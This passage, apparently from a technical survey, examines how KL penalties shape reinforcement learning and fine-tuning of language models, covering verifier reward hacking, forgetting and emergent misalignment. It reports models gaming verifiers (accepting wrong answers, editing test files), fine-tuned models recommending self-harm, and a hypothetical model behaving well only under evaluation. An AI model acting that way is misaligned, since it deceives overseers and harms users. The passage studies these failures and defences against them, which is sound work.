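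*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a workable method similar to pessimistic imitation, but the method selects outputs instead of serving as a reference for a penalty. It draws a candidate answer from one of k models, chosen at random. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all k. If no candidate passes after a set number of rounds, it abstains. When s is 1, it weights answers by their lowest probability under any model, as the pessimistic imitator does. With three models and s set to 2, it never returns an answer that only one of them could write. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes using how often each model's candidates pass to identify and exclude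 such models.

Even a perfect version of this approach would limit what a system could achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argues that rewards carry over to new situations better than behaviour does. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. A pessimistic imitator would keep stopping to ask about those steps, and the person might not know the answer. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but they offer no route to the best possible performance.

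## Reasoning models rewarded by automatic checks

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train it on problems whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. The verifier compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests, then gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

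The reward omits at least two things that designers care about. One is whether the solution is sound, which the verifier can get wrong. For example, code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that no test covers. The other is whether a person can read the working, because the verifier checks only the result.

### Why some recipes weakened or dropped the penalty

One of the original reasons for a KL penalty was that a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. That reason matters less here, because a program that checks a numerical answer against the correct one is just as accurate when the working is strange.

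*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL term. It argues that training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, but that learning to reason at length moves a model far from where it started, so the KL term is unnecessary there.

In 2025, DeepSeek kept the penalty on divergence from the reference policy but made it weak. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without first imitating worked solutions, it used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. With that coefficient, one unit of reward would offset roughly 1,000 nats of divergence, though the training algorithm rescales rewards, so the figure is only a guide. The DeepSeek-R1 paper also notes that subtracting a penalty from the reward at every token discourages long answers,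 which these models need.

These are good reasons to think that a strong penalty would hold back reasoning, but they don't show that the omitted variables are safe without one. DAPO's main results are scores on competition mathematics, which don't measure how readable the working is.

### Long text and short decisions

A penalty summed over tokens also affects some parts of a response more than others. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as a series of attempts. In each attempt, the model writes some working and a candidate answer, then decides whether to stop or try again. The same network writes the attempts and makes the decisions, so the division is only a way of analysing its training.

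For a response with several attempts, the penalty is

β × Σ over attempts [Σ over tokens log(π/π_ref) + log(π/π_ref) for the decision]

An attempt of 300 tokens adds 300 terms to the sum, while the decision to stop or continue adds one. If the wording of the attempt diverges from the reference by only 0.01 nats per token, that adds 3 nats. If the reference stops 90% of the time after a wrong answer and the new policy stops only 30% of the time, this large change in behaviour adds about 1 nat.

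The reward has no such imbalance, because one number for the whole response scales the updates to both parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the combined objective keeps the wording close to the reference policy but leaves the decision comparatively free to change.

Deciding whether to keep or reject an answer can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose a model gets each attempt right with probability p, always keeps a correct answer, and rejects a wrong one with probability r, trying again after each rejection. Its final accuracy is then p / [1 − (1 − p) r]. If p is 20%, accuracy is 20% when the model never rejects an answer, 33% when it rejects half its wrong answers, and 71% when it rejects 90% of them.

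Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised training on worked examples that included checking and revision. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the reinforcement learning model was right 34% of the time and the supervised model was never right. On unfamiliar problems, the reinforcement learning model still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers, while the supervised model almost stopped rejecting its own.

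This supports the claim that good decisions drive the improvement, but it doesn't test the claim about the penalty because the experiment did not vary the KL coefficient. The imbalance also depends on the assumption that each token diverges by a similar amount. A single token can incur a large penalty if the reference policy almost never produces it.

Even so, the penalty for a short decision need not grow with the length of the text that follows, just as the silent teacher's penalty stopped growing. If one in a thousand of the reference's programs only recognises the test inputs, a policy that always takes this shortcut diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats, however long the program is. Changing the style of 2,000 tokens of working by 0.01 nats each adds up to 20 nats. A summed penalty may therefore protect the readability of long working better than it protects the soundness of the solution.

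### A limit on distance, not direction

Moya and colleagues work out what a KL penalty guarantees when a verifier accepts some wrong answers. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Training maximises p − βK, where p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response and K is the KL divergence from the reference, averaged over problems.

If training follows the exact gradient, this objective never falls. It starts at p₀, the reference's pass rate, because K is zero there. At any later time, p − βK is at least p₀, so

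K ≤ (p − p₀) / β ≤ (1 − p₀) / β

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can then differ from its value under the reference by at most √(K/2).

In the earlier example, the reference answers correctly 20% of the time and hacks 5% of the time. With β at 1, K is at most 0.75, so the bound allows the probability of a hack to rise by 61 percentage points, to 66%. The best policy under the penalty hacks far less often than that, 9.5% of the time, and answers correctly 38% of the time.

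The bound alone guarantees that hacks stay at or below 10% only if K is at most 0.005. This requires a β of 150, at which the odds of an accepted answer rise by less than 1%. The bound applies to any set of responses, so it also limits the gain in correct answers to 5 percentage points.

The bound guarantees that hacking stays rare only if it is rare under the reference policy and the KL limit is small. The penalty doesn't make hacking rarer, because it doesn't distinguish hacks from correct answers.

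### References that already contain the exploit

At the KL-penalised optimum, an exploit that the reference policy already produces makes up the same share of the accepted answers to each problem as it did under the reference policy. The harm can still grow considerably, as this made-up example with one easy and one hard problem shows. The last two columns give the limit as β approaches zero.

| Problem | Reference: correct | Reference: hacks | Weak penalty: correct | Weak penalty: hacks |
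|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| Hard | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Hacks make up 4.5% of the reference policy's responses across the two problems, which a designer might consider rare. After optimisation they make up 27.5%, almost entirely because of the hard problem, where the reference policy seldom passes and half of its passes are hacks.

This also complicates monitoring. A developer who pools the accepted answers would see the share of hacks rise from 10% to 27.5%, even though the mix on each problem has not changed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, calculate that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they measure the share on each problem and then average.

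Training without a penalty need not preserve the mix. In the simplest case there is one problem and three possible responses: a correct answer, a hack and a rejected answer. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each, Moya and colleagues show that exact gradient training changes the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer at the rate

(1 − p) × (p_H − p_G)

where p_H is the probability of the hack, p_G that of the correct answer, and p their sum. Whichever is more common at the start becomes more so. A reference that hacks 5% of the time and is correct 20% of the time would shed some of its hacking relative to its correct answers, while one with the figures reversed would move toward hacking.

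A neural network shares its parameters across responses, so two effects determine the outcome. The first, called hack bias, always favours hacks and grows with their share of the accepted answers. The second, called leakage, depends on what the network learns when it shifts from rejected to correct answers. Leakage adds to the growth of hacking if the same change also favours hacks over correct answers, and opposes that growth if the change favours correct answers instead.

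Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulation where the policy started with a pass rate of two-thirds. Leakage was initially −1 and hack bias was 4 times the share of hacks among accepted answers, so the share would initially grow only if it started above 25%. Correctness rose throughout training when the share of hacks started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. The verifier's reward rose in every case.

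They found the same danger in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt included a hint with that pair correct and the rest wrong. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that would fail, so it could already hack the verifier. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of zero.

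| Stage | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The audited runs used the true labels of some accepted answers to estimate which change in the model would make hacks more likely, then moved the model in the opposite direction. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took about 72 labels per run.

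The experiment doesn't test anchoring, but the reweighting formula gives a rough estimate of what it could have achieved. Before reinforcement learning, 44% of the accepted answers were correct. If that mix were the same on every problem, the best policy under a very weak KL penalty would be correct about 44% of the time, which is far better than 2.2% but far worse than what the audits achieved. A stronger penalty would have lowered the figure by keeping more of the rejected answers.

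### When the penalty preserves a bad mix

An effective penalty also removes any improvement that training would have made to the mix of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has one correct and one wrong answer, both accepted. If a policy has come to favour the correct answer more strongly than the reference does, a penalty that restores the reference's odds makes the wrong answer more common. The reward doesn't counteract this because both answers earn 1.

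Li and colleagues observed such a case in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had 101,706 parameters and learned to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems. Its answer was always one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string.

The verifier accepted exactly one wrong string per problem in every condition. The conditions differed in how widely those strings were shared, from a different string for each problem to the same string for all 64. An audit that counted the verifier's errors would find no difference between the conditions.

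The researchers planted the wrong strings in the supervised training that produced the reference, where they made up 3% of the target answers. The reference was correct 44.1% of the time. On an average problem, 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. After reinforcement learning without a KL penalty:

- When each problem had its own wrong string, 2.5% of accepted answers were wrong and accuracy reached 97.4%.
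- When all problems shared one wrong string, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong and accuracy reached 84.0%, with large differences between runs.

The reason lies in how the updates from different problems combine. Training compares each answer's reward with the model's average reward on that problem. If the pass rate is V, an accepted answer receives a push of 1 − V and a rejected one a push of −V. Suppose the model gives some wrong string equally often on every problem, a fraction u of problems accept it, and updates carry over equally between problems. The net push is then proportional to

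u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A string that passes the check on 60% of problems becomes more common while the pass rate is 50%, and less common once the pass rate reaches 80%. If a string passes on only one of the 64 problems, training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to produce it in general, and part of that effect carries over to the problem where it earns a reward.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that updates from one problem could not affect another. The effect of sharing a wrong string disappeared. However, the formula is only a guide, because real models don't give a wrong string equally often on every problem, and the researchers found that the influences omitted from the formula were about as large as the one it describes.

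They then added a KL penalty to the condition where each problem had its own wrong string. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share of accepted answers that were wrong back to the reference policy's level, but accuracy, averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

The reweighting formula explains this loss. If the model gave only accepted answers, in the same proportions as the reference, about 12.8% would be wrong, for an accuracy of about 0.87. The rest of the drop comes from rejected answers, which keep some probability when β is 0.3. The penalty preserved behaviour as intended, but that behaviour was worse than what training would have reached without the penalty.

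A KL penalty should help in the opposite case, where all problems share a wrong string. In that case, the researchers trained on sampled answers, as developers of large models do, and used no KL penalty. The share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose 66 percentage points above the reference policy's. At the exact optimum, a KL penalty would have kept the share at the reference's level.

Designers may not know in advance which case they face. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, as well as on the verifier. With one common training algorithm, the three smallest learning rates made each problem's own wrong string rarer in all ten runs, and the two largest made it more common in all ten. At every learning rate where training remained stable, however, wrong answers were more common when more problems accepted the same one.

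Li and colleagues suggest that their results might explain why some earlier studies of larger language models found that models only inherit hacking from the reference, while others found that training amplifies it. The verifier's errors were specific to each task in one study that found only inheritance, whereas in one that found amplification, the model could edit the test file, a trick that works on every task. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how often the same wrong answer passes across tasks in those larger models. Li and colleagues' experiment also used answers only two digits long, and the model didn't have to discover any exploit.

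Repairing the verifier avoids the choice between the reference's mix and whatever training produces. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started from a model that knew both a shared wrong string and a separate one for each problem. One repair removed the shared string from the accepted answers, the other removed all the separate ones, and each eliminated 64 errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and the gap widened to 38 points at a higher learning rate. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so developers could not have used it to identify the better repair.

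### Language mixing and readable reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for clear working and for working that no person can follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's working was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, even though its training included the weak KL term.

The reweighting formula gives the amount of language mixing an exact optimiser would produce. Suppose that on some problem, the reference mixes languages 5% of the time, and reaches an accepted answer 60% of the time when it mixes and 50% when it uses one language. As β approaches zero, the odds of mixing rise by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, which raises mixing to only about 6%. Resetting the reference doesn't change this limit. Mixing would become common only if the reference already mixed languages often, or if mixed reasoning reached an accepted answer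 many times more often on that problem. Actual training can depart from this optimum, as the multiplication experiments show, so the calculation doesn't explain what happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-R1's developers first trained the model on readable worked examples, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. They also added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It measures only the choice of language, so whether a reader can follow the argument remains an omitted variable. DeepSeek's comparison tested the language reward and not the KL coefficient, so it doesn't show whether a stronger penalty for moving away from a readable reference would have worked as well.

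## Skills and traits outside the training task

Training a language model on mathematics might also change how well it translates French or whether it gives dangerous medical advice. These omitted variables appear only on prompts outside the training task. Researchers can measure them directly by testing the model on other tasks before and after training.

The usual objective doesn't directly constrain skills and traits outside the training task. Developers average both the proxy reward and the KL divergence over the training prompts, so the policy's behaviour on other prompts doesn't affect the objective's value. The covariance rule doesn't apply to those prompts either. If a model had separate parameters for every prompt, training on one prompt would leave its behaviour on the others unchanged, with or without a penalty. Real models share parameters across prompts, so training on one task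 changes behaviour on others, and a penalty on the training prompts limits that change only indirectly.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI met this problem when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, which gave them the reference policy. They then optimised the model against a learned reward model, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

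People strongly preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation of a passage) and a French-to-English translation test. The training prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% involved classification or question answering, so the KL penalty rarely compared the two policies on prompts like those in the benchmarks.

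The researchers tried two remedies. One was to raise the KL coefficient, but this lowered the reward significantly, and no value they tried fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. The other was to combine the reinforcement-learning updates with updates that made text from GPT-3's original training data more likely, using eight times as many text examples as reinforcement-learning episodes. This pretraining mix reduced the performance losses on every benchmark, and people liked the answers about as much as before. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

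The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation than the choice of reference. The pretraining mix trains the model directly on a wide range of text, while a larger KL coefficient only strengthens the comparison with the reference on customers' prompts. Imitation training might already have damaged some of the reference model's skills, but Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they used GPT-3 itself as the reference.

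The two remedies also measure change in opposite directions. Making ordinary text more likely is equivalent to reducing KL(text ‖ π), an average over what people wrote. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is an average over what the new policy writes, so it barely increases when the policy stops doing something the reference did only occasionally. Suppose the reference does something 1% of the time and the new policy does it one time in a million. The usual penalty is 0.010 nats, and it would be almost the same if the behaviour disappeared. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 0.082 nats and grows without limit as the behaviour disappears.

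The pretraining mix can also improve a skill beyond the reference's level, because its target is human text rather than the reference's behaviour. The experiment changed the prompts, the direction and the target at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the KL divergence on the new task predicts catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. If it does, developers could monitor forgetting without testing every old skill.

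They trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, and varied the training settings across dozens of models. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

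Reinforcement learning raised performance on the new task while leaving the old skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task, but the models lost much more of their old skills. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other skills. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general skills but faced the same trade-off in supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

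To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 4 with any even digit.

The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained (R²) for several measures of change. The KL divergences and the total variation distance compare predictions on the new task.

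| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(reference ‖ new policy) | 0.96 |
| KL(new policy ‖ reference), the usual penalty | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the network's weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in its internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the small network, both directions of KL predicted forgetting about equally well. In the language models, the R² for KL(reference ‖ new policy) was lower, at 0.71. The researchers attribute the lower value to noise in estimating divergence and accuracy. That is plausible, but a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting would also lower R². A developer relying on this measure would have a much less certain forecast than the small network's results suggest.

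### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Policies that solve a task equally well can be at very different distances from the reference. Before further training, the small network had learned to spread its answers equally over the five digits of the right parity. If supervised fine-tuning teaches it to label every even digit "0", it becomes perfectly accurate but moves about log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the equal spread. A network that kept the equal spread would be just as accurate without moving.

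Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the answers the network learned to give, not from the training algorithm.

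Reinforcement learning tends to find policies close to the original because it learns from the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would hardly ever give. A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. The researchers tested both explanations on the chemistry task with four methods that varied the two features separately. Methods that used the model's own answers forgot little and those that used outside answers forgot more, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

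The always-passing policy closest to the reference is the reference restricted to its passing answers and rescaled. Its KL divergence from the reference is −log p₀, where p₀ is the reference's pass rate. If the reference passes 20% of the time, the divergence is 1.6 nats. The KL-penalised optimum approaches this policy as β approaches zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of reinforcement learning converges to it even without a penalty.

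The proof requires each update to match the reweighted distribution almost exactly, which ordinary gradient steps are not guaranteed to do. In the three-response model of Moya and colleagues, exact gradient training without a penalty changed the ratio between two kinds of passing answer, although that ratio is unchanged in the closest policy. The proof also assumes a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. The experiments therefore give better evidence than the theorem does that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting policy in practice.

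If forgetting depends only on the divergence, a KL penalty protects old skills by keeping the divergence small, much like the early-stopping effect that Gao and colleagues found. To forget less without learning less, the model has to reach the same performance at a smaller divergence. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts PPO's limit on large updates to supervised training. In experiments on mathematics and human values, it reports about the same performance on the new task as ordinary fine-tuning and better preservation of general skills.

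Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, and they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models. Their language-model experiments had no KL penalty, so they show that divergence and forgetting are correlated but don't test anchoring.

### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can change a model's conduct as well as its skills. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, in some cases recommending self-harm. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The omitted variable here is the model's conduct on unrelated prompts.

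Emergent misalignment is a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless or concern only one narrow subject. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested defences that such a company could apply during training. It used four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. Each contained 6,000 examples, with a tenth held back for testing.

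One defence added a KL penalty toward the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1, to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The penalty compared the two models only on the fine-tuning data. Another defence mixed in extra data from a general collection of harmless requests. In one version, the original model wrote the answers, and the extra data amounted to 5% of the fine-tuning set.

The researchers then asked each model general questions and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from a model with 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, that percentage was 0.08%.

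| Dataset | General questions, no defence | General questions, KL penalty | General questions, extra data | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, KL penalty | Same subject, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 54.1 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.5 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

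The KL penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by 90% to 92% on all four datasets, even though it was never computed on such questions. It also made the answers more coherent. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction ranged from 86% to 100%, but that model still gave misaligned answers to 5.8% of general questions after training on the legal dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run.

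The penalty also reduced harmful answers on the subject of the fine-tuning data by between 31% and 62% in the smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they use the harmful answers to stand in for unusual behaviour that a customer may have a legitimate reason to teach a model within one narrow subject. The extra data left this behaviour almost unchanged.

A penalty on changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect. After training on the legal dataset, the model gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of general questions with this penalty and 25.3% without it. The penalty hardly affected answers about law either, so the strengths tested may have been too low. The result is also consistent with the small-network experiment, where changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly.

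### What the penalty costs on legitimate tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the KL penalty on harmless tasks. One was algebra in which symbols sometimes changed meaning, so a plus sign might stand for a different operation. Another was answering questions about passages in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. A third was school mathematics, for which they used a smaller model and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

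| Task | Before training | Training without KL | Training with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, ordinary symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Algebra, changed symbols (three versions) | 0 to 1 | 30 to 38 | 0 to 1 |
| Faroese questions | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

The model trained with the penalty learned nothing about the changed symbols. That task requires it to replace answers it was nearly certain of, and the penalty is largest for this kind of change. The Faroese task also started from a score of zero, but the penalty did no harm there, possibly because the answers were phrases from the passage, which the original model could already copy even if it usually replied in some other form.

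The failure on the changed symbols is still more complete than the penalty alone would suggest. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability q, and fine-tuning raises it to p. The fine-tuning loss plus λ times the usual KL penalty is then lowest when

log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)] = 1 / (λp)

If q is one in a million and λ is 0.1, the optimal p is about 69%, or about 91% with the KL divergence reversed. An exact optimiser would therefore have learned at least part of the task. How the training code scaled the penalty, or how long training ran, may have made it more restrictive than its coefficient implies.

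In school mathematics, a stronger penalty did much more harm. Accuracy fell from 87.7% at a coefficient of 0.1 to 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1, which is lower than before training.

### A change shared between prompts

A simple example shows why it matters which prompts the penalty covers. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice on the training subject, measured in log-odds, is the sum of a general tendency g, which affects every prompt, and a specific tendency s, which affects only prompts on that subject.

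Fine-tuning on bad advice raises g + s. If g and s start at zero and are equally easy to change, gradient training raises them equally, because the loss depends only on their sum. A penalty on the training prompts also depends only on the sum, so it can reduce the total change but can't shift it from g to s. A penalty on other prompts depends only on g, so the penalty can be avoided by changing only s.

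The table gives an example in which both kinds of prompt start with bad advice 0.1% of the time.

| Training | Rise in g | Rise in s | Bad advice, training subject | Bad advice, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 3 | 29% | 2.0% |
| Penalty on the training prompts | 2 | 2 | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on other prompts | 0 | 6 | 29% | 0.1% |

Kaczér and colleagues found a similar contrast when they also trained on the original model's answers to other prompts. This defence preserved the behaviour on the training subject and greatly reduced misalignment elsewhere, as the last row of the example would suggest. It is closely related to a KL penalty on those other prompts, because if the answers are samples from the reference, making them more likely reduces KL(π_ref ‖ π) there.

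The model also fits some of the results for the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. For the security dataset, the penalty left about 55% of the rise in the log-odds of harmful answers on the training subject and 53% of the rise on general questions. But for medicine, it left 89% on the training subject and only 52% on general questions, so it must have changed where the fine-tuned model learned the behaviour as well as how strongly. These percentages are rough because the starting rates are very low and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned.

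If a model's general tendencies change together with its specific ones, the divergence on the new task will predict changes elsewhere, as it did for Shenfeld and colleagues. That prediction should fail once training includes other prompts. When Kaczér and colleagues added such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model gave about as many harmful medical answers as the undefended model, but only a quarter as many misaligned answers to general questions. They don't report the divergence for these two models, but the similar rates of harmful medical answers suggest that a large change on the new task doesn't always bring a large change elsewhere.

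### Penalising change on other prompts

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a KL penalty on data from other domains to keep a harmful behaviour narrow. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo's team found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the parameters than misalignment in one domain, and that the general solution is more stable. This explanation for why misalignment usually spreads resembles a version of the simple model in which g is easier to change than s.

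The penalty suppressed the spread, but the misalignment generalised again after a little further training without the penalty. A company would therefore have to apply the penalty whenever anyone trained the model further on the same kind of data. It couldn't enforce this if it released the model's parameters.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited set of examples of good behaviour to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading. Mixing the examples into the training data was not enough. A KL penalty on the same examples did better than more sophisticated methods, but all the methods showed a trade-off between learning the new task and preserving good behaviour.

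This is compatible with the conclusion of Kaczér and colleagues that mixing in carefully selected data was the best defence overall, because they applied the KL penalty to the fine-tuning data, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it to the well-behaved examples. A KL penalty on other prompts has two likely advantages over training on ready-made answers. It encourages the model to keep its own style instead of learning someone else's, and it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the one in the example. The results with extra data support the point about style. For all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model gave fewer incoherent answers to general questions when the original model had written the extra answers than when they came from the general collection.

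### Which prompts to choose

A penalty on other prompts directly protects an omitted variable only if some of those prompts elicit behaviour that depends on it. For example, a penalty on polite conversations might not stop the model from giving dangerous financial advice. Shared parameters can extend the protection further, but only indirectly. Freezing omitted attributes poses a similar difficulty, but here the developer only has to find situations where an attribute matters and doesn't have to measure the attribute itself.

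Kaczér and colleagues automated part of this choice. They made several models misaligned on purpose, then searched the general collection for answers to which these models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, since such answers should best counteract misalignment. They also removed refusals, because adding too many made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

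With 5% extra data, this method reduced misalignment on general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and preserved behaviour on the training subject. It worked for the code dataset even though the deliberately misaligned models had trained only on law, medicine and security. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 5% was less effective. After training on the medical dataset, 7.9% of answers to general questions were still misaligned, compared with 2.5% under the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. Increasing the extra data to 50% substantially reduced misalignment again but made training more expensive.

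This selection method requires examples of the failure it protects against. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* considers cases where developers have none. For example, a model might behave well whenever it appears to be under evaluation and badly after release, so testing would not reveal the problem. Developers would then have no obvious prompts for comparing it with the reference.

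*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* proposes finding unwanted concepts in the model's internal activations and removing them during fine-tuning, so that the model can't rely on them to learn the task. This method needs no extra prompts, but someone still has to recognise which concepts to remove, which takes a lot of manual work. Automated methods were not yet as good as people at interpreting the concepts. The paper also acknowledges that for emergent misalignment, examples of good behaviour on other prompts are probably more effective when developers have them.
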